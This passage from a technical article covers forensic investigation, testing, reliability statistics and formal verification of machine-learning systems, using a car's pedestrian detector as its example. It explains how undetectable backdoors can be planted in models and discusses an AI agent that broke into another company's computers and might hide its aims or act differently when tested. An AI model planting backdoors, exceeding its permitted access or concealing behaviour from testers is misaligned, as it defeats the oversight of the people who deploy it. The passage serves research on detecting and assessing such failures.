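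Kaul and colleagues tested attackers who knew the design of their detector but not its secret bits, and detection fell to between 84 and 90 per cent. Those attackers tried to avoid detection, which matters for monitoring during operation. They didn't try to imitate a hardware fault, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker tries to make an investigator blame the hardware.

### Comparing records from different places

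In the electricity industry, analysts usually determine by hand whether a failure was an accident or an attack, combining physical measurements with computer logs. Ahsan and colleagues automated part of this work for the software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small energy sources. Their program traces how a measurement moves through the software until it influences a command to the equipment. An analyst then compares the value at the sensor in the field, in the network message, in the application's log, and in later steps of the calculation.

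Different causes leave different patterns:

- If the sensor, message and log agree on a value that is far outside the historical range, the likely cause is a fault in the equipment.
- If the message and log agree with each other but not with the sensor, someone probably changed the value on its way.
- If the value arrives intact and then changes unexpectedly inside the program, the method concludes that an attacker has corrupted the memory.

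Ahsan and colleagues work through five cases. In the first, all three records show a magnitude of about 1.97 million, outside the normal range, and the analyst correctly finds a fault. In the second, the sensor shows 1.16 million and the message 1.43 million, and the analyst correctly finds that someone injected false data. In the third and fourth, the analyst correctly identifies corrupted memory.

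The fifth case shows how the method can go wrong. The equipment has failed, and the sensor again shows 1.97 million, but an attacker who wants to mislead the investigation changes the message to 1.90 million. The records now disagree, which matches the pattern for false data instead of the pattern for a fault, so the analyst blames an attack. But the attacker didn't cause the failure, and the faulty equipment may stay in service. Asking whether an incident was an accident or an attack can be the wrong question, since one incident can contain both.

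A cosmic ray can also change a value inside a running program. The method would presumably match this soft error to the third pattern and report an attack, because it has no separate pattern for soft errors. The five cases don't cover this situation.

The evidence for the method is still limited. The team invented the event records for the cases, modelling them on how such events appear in practice, and gives no accuracy figures. An analyst still has to choose the relevant path through the software and draw the conclusion. Even so, comparing records seems more promising than classifying a single corrupted input, because an attacker has to falsify several records consistently to avoid a contradiction.

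The same approach would work in the example car. An investigator could compare the image that left the camera with the image that reached the network, then run the second image through an unchanged copy of the detector on healthy hardware. If the copy finds the pedestrian, something went wrong in the car's memory or processor. If it doesn't, the cause is in the image or the model itself. Either result helps locate the fault but doesn't show who was responsible.

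### Bad labels, poisoning and backdoors

If the cause is in the model, it may date from training, months or years before the failure. An investigator might find 300 images of children labelled "traffic cone" in the training data. One wrong label is no evidence either way, but 300 may show a pattern. If one tired annotator mislabelled them all in an afternoon, along with many other kinds of mistake, an accident is more likely. If they come from an outside contributor and all the children wear the same badge, poisoning is more likely. Neither pattern is proof, because honest annotators can also be consistently wrong, and some poisoned images have correct labels.

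The investigator can also test whether the suspicious images caused the failure by removing them, retraining the model and seeing whether the failure disappears. Even if it does, the investigator won't know from this test why the images were there.

Backdoors are harder to classify because ordinary training can produce something very similar by chance. For example, anyone who knows about the jacket pattern that lowers the detector's score can use it like a trigger, even if nobody planted that weakness.

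Retraining from trusted data helps here too. If several new networks react to the same pattern, the sensitivity probably comes from the data or the task. If none do, it is more likely that someone planted the sensitivity, but it could also be a natural quirk of one network, like those Crawford and colleagues found.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it can be impossible in principle to tell an accident from an attack by examining the model. They consider a customer who pays an untrusted company to train a classifier, and give two constructions for a backdoor.

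The first works for any classifier and relies on *digital signatures*, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a hidden check that changes the model's answer if part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest. Without the key, nobody who only queries the model can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. Someone who reads its code might notice the signature check.

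In the second construction, the company trains the model on the customer's own data with the standard algorithm, and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm uses. Even someone with the finished weights and all the training data cannot efficiently tell the resulting model from one trained without tampering. The proof covers simple models whose random first layer stays fixed during training, but not deep networks like a pedestrian detector.

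Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve, which is a standard but unproven assumption in cryptography. They show that some backdoors can escape every efficient inspection, but not that the ones attackers use today do. Because some can, an investigator who finds no backdoor in a model from an untrusted supplier can't rule out that the supplier planted one.

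A saved copy of the image that caused the failure could help more than inspecting the weights. In the signature construction, a triggering input contains a valid signature, which a random input has practically no chance of containing. An investigator who had that input and could inspect the model would have very strong evidence that someone planted the backdoor. Triggering inputs in the second construction provide no such evidence because they differ only slightly from ordinary ones.

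### Confusion or a goal

When a language model acts as an agent, investigators may have to consider the system's own aims as well as those of the people around it. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI attributed no malicious intent to its models. Even without malice, there are at least two possible explanations when an agent breaks into another company's computers. It may have mistaken those computers for part of its exercise, or it may have recognised that they were off limits and continued because a break-in served its task. Clearer instructions might prevent a repeat in the first case but might not in the second, where the developer would have to change the training or restrict what the agent can reach.

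The list of commands may look the same whether the agent was confused or pursuing a goal. But unlike with a human suspect, investigators can put a model back in the same situation many times and change one circumstance. They might tell it plainly that the server belongs to another company. Confusion becomes more plausible if the agent then stops, and a goal becomes more plausible if it continues and hides what it is doing. They could also remove the benefit of breaking in and see whether the agent still tries.

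An agent may behave differently in these experiments if it recognises that it is being tested, and an agent pursuing a goal may also stop pursuing it when it expects to be caught. The reasoning a model writes before it acts is useful evidence, but it may leave out what drove the action. Repeated runs measure a tendency, so they can make one explanation of the original event more likely but cannot prove it.

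### The records an investigator needs

Most of these methods depend on records that someone has to start collecting before the failure. Ahsan and colleagues need an incident report, the sequence of events, the sensor measurements, the network messages, the application's logs, and older logs from normal operation. For the example car, a comparable list might look like this:

| Record | Question it helps to answer |
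|---|---|
| Images as they left the camera and as they reached the network | Did something change on the way? |
| Weight file at the time of the failure, with its fingerprint | Which bits changed, if any? |
| Intermediate values, detector outputs and braking commands | Where did the error start? |
| Memory errors, chip temperature and load | Was the hardware failing? |
| Log-ins, software updates and repairs | Who could have made a change? |
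| Source, annotator and date of every training label | Do the wrong labels share an origin? |
| Training code, random seeds and saved earlier versions | Does retraining reproduce the failure? |
| Recordings of normal drives | Is this value unusual at all? |

In the energy software, an analyst can often make up for missing records from inside the program, because a changed value usually reappears in later steps. Missing sensor readings or network messages are more serious, because the analyst needs them to tell a fault from tampering in transit. Small clock errors matter little, since the method uses only the order of events, but noisy measurements can produce a false match.

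The records also need protection from the attacker. In the fifth energy case, changing one value in a message was enough to mislead the analyst. If the sensor had digitally signed its readings, the analyst could have told which value was authentic, and might then have looked for a fault as well as an intruder. Storing copies of the logs outside the car would preserve them if someone broke into its computer and deleted the originals.

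A car can't keep every image, so it would have to hold the last minute or so and save it permanently when something goes wrong. The detector can't trigger the save, because it doesn't register its own misses. A better trigger would be the driver braking hard after the radar has detected an object and the network has detected no pedestrian.

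## How much reliability can testing demonstrate?

An investigation begins after a failure, but a carmaker has to judge before release how often its detector will fail. Suppose the detector fails in a random encounter with a pedestrian with probability $p$, and engineers test it in $n$ independent encounters that follow the operational profile. The probability that it passes every test is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

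If $p$ were 10⁻³, the detector would pass 3,000 tests in a row only about 5 per cent of the time. When a detector does pass them all, the engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that $p$ is below 10⁻³. For a claim with confidence $c$, they need

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{-\ln(1-c)}{p}$$

tests without a failure:

| Claimed limit on $p$ | Confidence | Failure-free tests |
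|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 95% | 299 |
| 10⁻³ | 95% | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 95% | 29,956 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 99% | 46,050 |

A 95 per cent confidence level means that a detector which fails more often than the limit allows has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the test. If one test fails, the engineers need about 4,700 tests instead of 2,995 to support the limit of 10⁻³.

Bloomfield and Rushby add that the test equipment must reproduce the real environment, someone must be able to tell correctly whether each test succeeded, and nothing that affects failures may change over time. Independence is also hard to achieve with a camera that takes ten pictures a second, because 3,000 images taken over five minutes could all show the same pedestrian.

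*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models an assessor who has some doubt that the tests are independent. In this model, running more failure-free tests eventually reduces the assessor's confidence in the system, presumably because an endless run of successes could come from either a reliable system or a series of nearly identical tests. A few failures allow confidence to grow again, but the assessor then needs more tests, and even more if the failures were consecutive.

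### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation rules require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that nobody expects one during the service life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. Testing for 10⁹ hours would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running in parallel. By the formula above, demonstrating this rate with 95 per cent confidence would take three times as long.

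Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that test results say little about periods much longer than the test. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about the failure rate $\lambda$ and treats all values as equally plausible. After $n$ hours without a failure, the probability of another $t$ hours without one is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda(n+t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda n}\,d\lambda} = \frac{n}{n+t}.$$

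A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving a second year. Its chance of surviving 10⁹ hours is about 1 in 114,000. Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also found that faster tests, extrapolation from faults already repaired, and combinations of several programs did not solve the problem.

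Driverless cars would have an easier target than aircraft if they only had to match human drivers. In the United States, human drivers had about 10.9 deaths per billion miles in 2013. Researchers at the RAND Corporation calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they do no worse. According to Strigini (2021), 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The public may also expect driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even a tenth of Germany's present road deaths would be a disaster if driverless cars caused them. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers plausible, which is as demanding as the target for aircraft.

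Real fleets have now driven far enough to compare with these numbers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reported more than 20 million autonomous miles for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities. By September 2025, Waymo reported 127 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. At the human rate, that distance would produce 1.4 deaths on average, so a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a one in four chance of covering it without any. The mileage alone was still too small to show whether Waymo's death rate was lower than that of human drivers.

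Injuries are more common, so the evidence about them is stronger. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian. The study came from Waymo, and its result depends on how well the benchmark matches where and when the taxis drove. It covers whole cars with several kinds of sensor, so it can't be used to estimate how often a camera-based detector misses someone. Waymo also changed its software during those miles, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested.

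### Starting with some confidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. *Conservative Bayesian inference* uses this knowledge without asking for more detail than they can justify. An assessor states only a goal $\varepsilon$ for the failure probability and a confidence $\theta$ that the system meets it. Many probability distributions fit such a statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least support to the claim. For failure-free tests, the least favourable one puts probability $\theta$ exactly at the goal and the rest just above the limit $p$ that the assessor wants to demonstrate. After $n$ successes, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

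$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Suppose the carmaker is 90 per cent confident before testing that its detector fails in at most one encounter in 10,000, and wants to be 95 per cent confident that it fails in at most one in 1,000. It needs 830 failure-free tests instead of 2,995. If it were only 10 per cent confident in the one-in-10,000 rate before testing, it would need about 5,700.

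Zhao and colleagues apply the method to RAND's question, with a goal of one hundredth of the human death rate. An assessor with 90 per cent prior confidence that the vehicles meet this goal needs 69 million miles without a death, and one with 10 per cent needs 476 million. No amount of driving can support a claim of a death rate below the goal, because the assessor has not specified how likely a lower rate is.

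A single death removes this reduction in the required mileage. For a limit of 4.12 deaths per billion miles and 90 per cent prior confidence, the formula requires about 186 million miles without a death. With one death, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the requirement is 3.88 billion miles. This is because the assessor's stated beliefs allow for the possibility that any car meeting the goal is practically perfect, with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A death would then be strong evidence that this car doesn't meet the goal.

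*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that the result can also depend on how detailed the failure record is. Its example is a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes, so it can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm. In one scenario, the assessor assumes only that the total failure probability cannot be below a tiny minimum. If the record includes the type of the first failure, the assessor's confidence drops to zero and no amount of later success restores it, because a good monitor might almost never fail in that way. If the record shows only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further successes is enough to restore confidence.

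Leaving out information thus produces the more favourable verdict. The assessor can avoid the permanent loss of confidence by justifying a minimum probability for each type of failure separately. For the example car, the test log has to record missed pedestrians separately from ghost braking, and someone needs evidence about how rare each can realistically be. Salako and Muhammad also point out that this evidence is hard to collect, because after a monitor intervenes, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Engineers have to reconstruct it with a model that may be wrong.

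A new version of the software raises a similar problem. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. Zhao and colleagues find that if the engineers are certain the new version is at least as safe, it needs no further miles. If they are 99 per cent sure, it needs another 19 million. If they are 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed from scratch, because the engineers' 90 per cent confidence in the engineering goal applied only to the old version. Retraining can change every weight in a learned component, so a carmaker that retrains its detector every month may struggle to justify even 99 per cent confidence.

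### Letting the fleet grow slowly

A carmaker can build confidence in safety gradually instead of demonstrating a lifetime of safety on the first day. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, analyse a roll-out in which each period of safe operation supports a somewhat larger one. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a small fleet might run for 10⁵ hours in total in its first year. With strong prior confidence, conservative Bayesian inference lets engineers predict safe operation for about ten times as long as they have tested, so 10⁴ hours of testing would be enough. Safe operation in the first year then provides the evidence for a larger fleet in the second.

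Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of driverless cars, rejects the usual versions of this plan. In his slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), he concludes that roll-outs based on miles driven, phased deployment and arguments that the system is "probably perfect" won't work as people hope. He objects that the early stages expose pedestrians and other road users to a risk that nobody has yet shown to be acceptable. He would base each extension of the deployment on a safety case, with test results as only one part of it.

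Bloomfield and Rushby agree that accumulated mileage alone is a poor basis for confidence, and say that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it rests on justified prior confidence. They concede that early users face a higher risk, but consider this ethical if the initial risk is already tolerable. So the disagreement is largely about whether anyone has good grounds for confidence before the first car goes on the road.

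For conventional software, those grounds come from examining the requirements, the design and the code, and from the record of earlier systems that passed the same examination. Engineers can't examine a neural network's weights in this way. They also can't plausibly argue that a pedestrian detector is probably free of faults. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison of 16 detectors on six data sets in which errors persisted, and later detectors also kept missing people. If engineers instead base their prior confidence on the detector's test accuracy, they must not count the same tests again as new evidence.

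Zhao and colleagues suggest getting the confidence from a simple, conventional safety system that can stop the car. That may be reasonable for the car as a whole, but it provides no confidence in the detector. The approach also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and an attacker can make that assumption false. A fleet that attracts no attackers in its first year, when it has 100 cars, may attract many once it grows to a million.

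### Dividing the inputs into cells

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate a classifier's reliability by combining two kinds of evidence: how often each kind of input occurs, and how often small changes to such an input cause a mistake. They divide the possible inputs into $m$ small cells. If $O_i$ is the probability that an input in use falls into cell $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the probability that the classifier is wrong there, the overall failure probability is

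$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} O_i \lambda_i.$$

A crude version with two cells shows why both numbers matter. Suppose the detector misses 0.1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 10 per cent at dusk. If 5 per cent of encounters happen at dusk, it misses about 0.6 per cent overall. If a driver has 20 per cent of encounters at dusk, the same detector misses about 2.1 per cent. *CUBICS* (2026) similarly keeps a separate failure probability for each type of situation and updates it as evidence accumulates.

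Dong and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. They estimate from the data how far apart inputs with different correct labels lie, and make each cell small enough to contain only one correct label.
2. They estimate the operational profile by spreading each recorded data point over its surroundings and adding up the results.
3. They draw random inputs from each cell and count the classifier's mistakes.
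4. They combine the cells by the formula above, and use the uncertainty of the individual estimates to calculate an upper bound on $\lambda$.

They demonstrate this on points in a square, where each input is only two numbers. The square has 62,500 cells. The estimated failure probability is 0.489 per cent, and the upper bound they report, at 97.5 per cent confidence, is 0.490 per cent. Their formula gives that bound only if the figure they list as a variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound is about 0.88 per cent.

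The discrepancy with ordinary testing is larger. The classifier got 1.8 per cent of the test points wrong, and if those points followed the operational profile, as the method assumes, that figure would itself estimate the failure probability. The new method's estimate is about a quarter of that. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to the classifier's robustness, but it may also come from how the method treats cells that contain no labelled data. The method takes the classifier's most frequent answer in such a cell as correct, so a cell in which the classifier is always wrong gets a failure probability of zero.

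Images need further approximations, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Dong and colleagues tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that has to recognise pipes, barrels and other objects. They used a second network to compress each image from 196,608 numbers to eight, estimated the profile from those, and tested a random sample of small regions around real images. Adversarial training reduced the estimated failure probability. On a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign, it lowered average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the results suggested that this loss could outweigh the gain in robustness.

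The method rests on seven stated assumptions, including that the data represent the operational profile, that inputs within a cell are evenly distributed, and that the estimates for different cells are independent. Dong and colleagues admit that independence is hard to justify and that training data often don't match the operational profile, since developers prefer equal numbers of each class. The method is designed for random variation, so a rare adversarial example adds almost nothing to $\lambda$.

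### Tests that look for faults

Engineers testing to find and remove faults can choose unusual inputs, but the share of those tests that fail does not directly measure the failure rate in use.

Programmers often measure how much of their code the tests execute, since no test can reveal a fault in a line that never runs. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a counterpart for neural networks called *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's computing units whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test. The analogy is weak, because an image passes through the whole network and can activate many units without testing anything new. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) generated tests that raised neuron coverage and found that higher coverage went along with fewer defects detected, less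 natural images and predictions concentrated on fewer classes. Other researchers have proposed finer criteria, such as dividing each unit's range of outputs into sections and counting how many the tests reach. These are harder to satisfy, but a rarely used section need not correspond to a dangerous situation on the road.

*Metamorphic testing* does not need correct labels. Engineers alter an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, and check whether it does. For example, if they add light rain to a picture, a detector should still report the pedestrian it reported before. Tian, Pei and colleagues (2018) used this method in *DeepTest* to test networks that steer a car, and found thousands of cases in which rain, fog or blur changed the steering more than it should. Because the method checks only whether outputs are consistent, a detector that misses a child both with and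 without rain still passes.

*Mutation testing* evaluates the tests themselves. Engineers plant faults, for example by mislabelling some training images or altering trained weights, and check whether the tests detect them. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) found that faults planted before training resemble real faults more closely than faults planted in a trained network do. Planting faults before training also takes more computation, because each fault requires a new training run. A test set that detects every planted fault may still miss other kinds of fault.

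Simulators can produce dangerous situations that would be rare or unethical on a real road. By 2020, Waymo had driven over 10 billion simulated miles, according to Zhao and colleagues. At the human fatality rate, driving that far would result in about 109 deaths, so the distance would be more than enough to show that the cars were as safe as human drivers if simulated miles were as informative as real ones. That depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces whatever makes the car fail. Engineers can also simulate a rare situation 100 times more often than it occurs and give each failure a hundredth of the weight. This *importance sampling* greatly reduces the testing needed, but the engineers must know how often the situation occurs on real roads.

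### What can engineers measure against an attacker?

In *red-teaming*, people or programs play the attacker and try to make a system fail. One success proves that an attack is possible, but a lack of success is harder to interpret because the testers may have been less inventive than a real attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the researchers designed attacks around each defence, their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

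Statistical testing can't fill this gap, because an attacker with a printed pattern doesn't sample from the operational profile. Suppose the detector fails with probability $p$ in ordinary encounters and $q$ in encounters with an attacker, and a share $a$ of all encounters involves an attacker. The total failure probability is

$$(1-a)\,p + a\,q.$$

Random testing can estimate $p$, and red-teaming can give some idea of $q$ for particular attacks. The share of encounters that involve attacks, $a$, is harder to estimate because it can change suddenly. If $p = 10^{-4}$ and $q = 0.9$, attacks in one of every 100,000 encounters would raise the failure rate by only 9 per cent. Attacks in one of every 100 would make it about 90 times as high as without attacks, even though the detector had not changed.

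Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* that security assessments should measure the attacker's effort where reliability assessments measure time. A carmaker could record how many hours a team needed to find a working pattern, what it spent, how often it queried the detector and whether it had the weights. These figures don't require an estimate of $a$, and they can be used to compare two detectors, or one detector before and after a repair. They can also become outdated as soon as someone publishes a better method. Effort per victim may be much lower than effort per attack, because a pattern that works on one car probably works on every car with the same weights.

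The arithmetic from the start of this section also applies to red teams. If five teams each spend 200 hours on the detector and none succeeds, the carmaker can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 45 per cent of such teams would succeed. To bring that figure below 1 per cent, it would have to hire 299 teams and see them all fail. Even then, the claim would cover only teams like those it hired, working 200 hours each with that year's methods.

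## When can a proof rule failures out?

If every red team a carmaker hires fails, a better one might still succeed. A mathematical proof doesn't have this weakness, because it covers all the inputs in a stated set at once, including those that nobody has thought of trying. *Formal verification* of a network $f$ means proving a statement of the form

$$\forall x \in S:\; f(x) \in T,$$

where $S$ is a set of inputs and $T$ a set of acceptable outputs. For the example detector, $S$ might contain every image that differs from one particular photograph of a pedestrian by at most 2 of the 255 brightness steps in any value, and $T$ every output that reports a pedestrian.

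The proof rules out failure on every image in $S$, whether sensor noise or an attacker's careful search produced it. For these images, the carmaker needs neither an operational profile nor an estimate of how common attacks are. The proof gives no protection against noise or attacks that produce images outside $S$.

For neural networks, $S$ is usually a small region of the input domain, as Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust Machine Learning Systems*. They describe an attack as a deliberate change added to environmental noise, so $S$ has to be large enough to cover both. If noise changes a pixel by one step and an attacker adds two more, a proof that covers changes of up to two steps doesn't apply.

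### Interval bounds by hand

The simplest method, *interval bound propagation*, calculates a range for every number in the network, layer by layer. Take a tiny network with two inputs:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A positive $y$ means "pedestrian". At the point (1, 0), $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, so $y = 1$. The table shows what happens when both inputs are uncertain.

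| | Inputs uncertain by ±0.1 | Inputs uncertain by ±0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of $h_1$ | 1.7 to 2.3 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Range of $h_2$ | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Calculated range of $y$ | 0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| True range of $y$ | 0.7 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 1.9 |

The lower bound on $y$ in the third row is the lowest $h_1$ minus the highest $h_2$. With ±0.1 that is 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5, which proves that the network outputs "pedestrian" for every input in the set. With ±0.3 it is 1.1 − 1.6 = −0.5, so the method is inconclusive. The network is still safe in this case, since the true value of $y$ never falls below 0.1.

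The calculated range is too wide because the method bounds $h_1$ and $h_2$ separately, even though they depend on the same inputs. $h_1$ is lowest when $x_1 = 0.7$, and $h_2$ is highest when $x_1 = 1.3$, but $x_1$ can't have both values at once. In a deep network, the excess width grows from layer to layer.

### Tighter bounds and splitting into cases

*Linear bound propagation* keeps track of how each number depends on the inputs. With an uncertainty of ±0.3, both sums inside the ReLUs stay positive, so the ReLUs change nothing and

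$$y = (2x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) = x_1 - 2x_2.$$

The minimum is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, and the proof succeeds.

This no longer works exactly when a sum can be positive or negative. Keep $x_1$ between 0.7 and 1.3, but let $x_2$ lie anywhere between −1.1 and 0.3. The sum $z = x_1 + x_2$ then ranges from −0.4 to 1.6, and $h_2$ is sometimes $z$ and sometimes zero. Linear methods replace the bent curve with straight lines that enclose it. Over this range, ReLU($z$) never exceeds $0.8z + 0.32$, which gives

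$$y \geq (2x_1 - x_2) - 0.8(x_1 + x_2) - 0.32 = 1.2x_1 - 1.8x_2 - 0.32 \geq -0.02.$$

Interval bounds would give −0.5, so this is much better, but it still doesn't prove that $y$ is positive.

*Branch-and-bound* completes the proof by splitting the problem into two cases. If $x_1 + x_2$ is at least zero, then $y = x_1 - 2x_2$, which is at least 0.1. If the sum is negative, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = 2x_1 - x_2$, which is at least 1.1. Since $y$ is positive in both cases, it is positive everywhere in the set.

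With enough time, splitting can settle the question for any ReLU network (at least in ideal arithmetic), but a network with $k$ undecided ReLUs has up to $2^k$ cases, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. *Exact solvers* pass the either-or conditions to general programs for logic or integer optimisation, which face the same exponential growth in the worst case. Branch-and-bound tools calculate bounds for each case first and split it further only if the bounds leave it open. Their speed therefore depends heavily on which ReLU they split on. Davis (2026) had two existing tools test candidate splits before choosing one, and this consistently shortened verification.

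### Randomised smoothing

Another approach, *randomised smoothing*, doesn't need to look inside the network at all. A program adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, runs the network on each, and returns the most common answer. If the top answer has a probability of at least $p$ over all possible noise, and $p$ is above one half, then no change to the image shorter than

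$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the majority answer. Length here is ordinary Euclidean length, as in the earlier calculation of the distance to the nearest error.

The formula is also the same one that gave the distance to a flat boundary. An attacker who changes the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. For a given $p$, the shift does most harm if the errors lie behind a flat boundary at right angles to it. In that case, a shift of length $s$ lowers the probability of the top answer from $p$ to

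$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - s/\sigma\right),$$

which reaches one half exactly when $s = r$. Any other arrangement of the errors leaves the top answer at least as likely.

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is 0.58. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, the guarantee then covers a change of 0.4 of a brightness step to every value, or of 148 steps to a single value. A sticker that covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each value by half the brightness range produces a change of length 43, far outside the guarantee. More noise increases the radius for a given $p$, but $p$ falls because the network has to recognise pedestrians in noisier images.

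The guarantee is statistical because nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network. If the car labels all 1,000 noisy copies of an image "pedestrian", the formula for failure-free tests gives $p \geq 0.993$ with 99.9 per cent confidence, and a radius of 0.62. For any given image, there is at most a one in a thousand chance that the random noise produces a false bound on $p$.

That uncertainty differs from the uncertainty in road tests because the defender generates the randomness, whereas in road tests it comes from traffic. The confidence level therefore holds however the attacker chose the image, provided the attacker can't predict or influence the noise. The method takes a lot of computation, since processing ten images a second with 1,000 copies of each would mean running the network 10,000 times a second.

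### What current tools achieve

The classic test for verification tools is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to help aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs, which describe the state of the aircraft, and 300 ReLUs in six layers. When researchers first tried to verify ten properties of these networks, some proofs took days and others never finished.

Three tools have since solved all 186 ACAS Xu tasks within a limit of 116 seconds per task, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that uses linear bounds without splitting, managed only 54 of the 139 proofs, which shows the value of splitting.

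The main part of the competition had 3,373 tasks on 467 networks, the largest with 138 million weights. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on a GPU. It produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, which is 94 per cent of the tasks. (The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved nearly as many. Its developers created it in two months with an AI coding tool.)

The people who propose the tasks also choose their difficulty, so the 94 per cent doesn't measure how much of machine learning can now be verified. Many tasks concern small networks, and time limits are often a few minutes or less. One set has 200 tasks on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. Its proposers left out images that simple linear bounds could already verify, and α,β-CROWN settled 80 per cent of the tasks within 100 seconds each. In another set, built to be hard, it settled 38 of 60.

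Certified accuracy is more informative. It is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool proves that no allowed change alters the answer. The table shows the best result for each setting among the networks used for that hard set. The set's proposer describes these networks as state of the art. α,β-CROWN, the tool used for these figures, had up to 1,000 seconds per image.

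| Images | Allowed change per value | Accuracy without changes | Certified accuracy | No verdict in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The 35.5 per cent in the second row is well below 61.6 per cent, the share of images on which Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood one attack of the same size. The certified network also gets 43 per cent of ordinary images wrong. Developers train such networks to be both accurate and easy to verify, and these aims conflict.

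Certified accuracy also depends on sampling. Each proof covers the surroundings of one test image, and the car will never meet exactly that image again. The 35.5 per cent is therefore an estimate of how often a proof would succeed on new images from the same source. As with any other test result, its relevance depends on how well those images match the operational profile. The ACAS Xu proofs are stronger in this respect because the system has only five inputs, so engineers can choose a region that covers all the situations they care about and verify it before the first flight.

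One task in the competition is close to the example detector. It uses a much-reduced version of the object detector YOLO on 52 × 52 pixel images. The network proposes five boxes in each of 169 grid cells. The property holds if, for every allowed change to the image, at least one box still identifies the same object with enough confidence.

### The missing specification

That property covers only one labelled photograph. A carmaker would prefer to prove that the detector finds every pedestrian, but that would require a complete specification of "pedestrian", which nobody has. Anyone who had one could use it in the car instead of the network. Delseny and colleagues therefore list *specifiability* separately from verifiability among the seven main challenges for certifying machine learning.

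For images, tools usually prove stability, which means that the answer stays the same near a given image. The stable answer can still be wrong. If a detector misses a skateboarder in the starting image, the verifier could prove that no small change to that image makes the detector detect the person. A proof about $S$ can also be correct while a backdoor still works, if $S$ contains no image with the trigger.

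Partial properties can avoid some of this difficulty. The ACAS Xu properties link physical situations to advisories, and other competition tasks require that an output rise when a certain input rises. Engineers could require that the detector's confidence not fall when a pedestrian's image gets larger, although they would have to define "larger" in terms of pixels.

### Sets that look like fog

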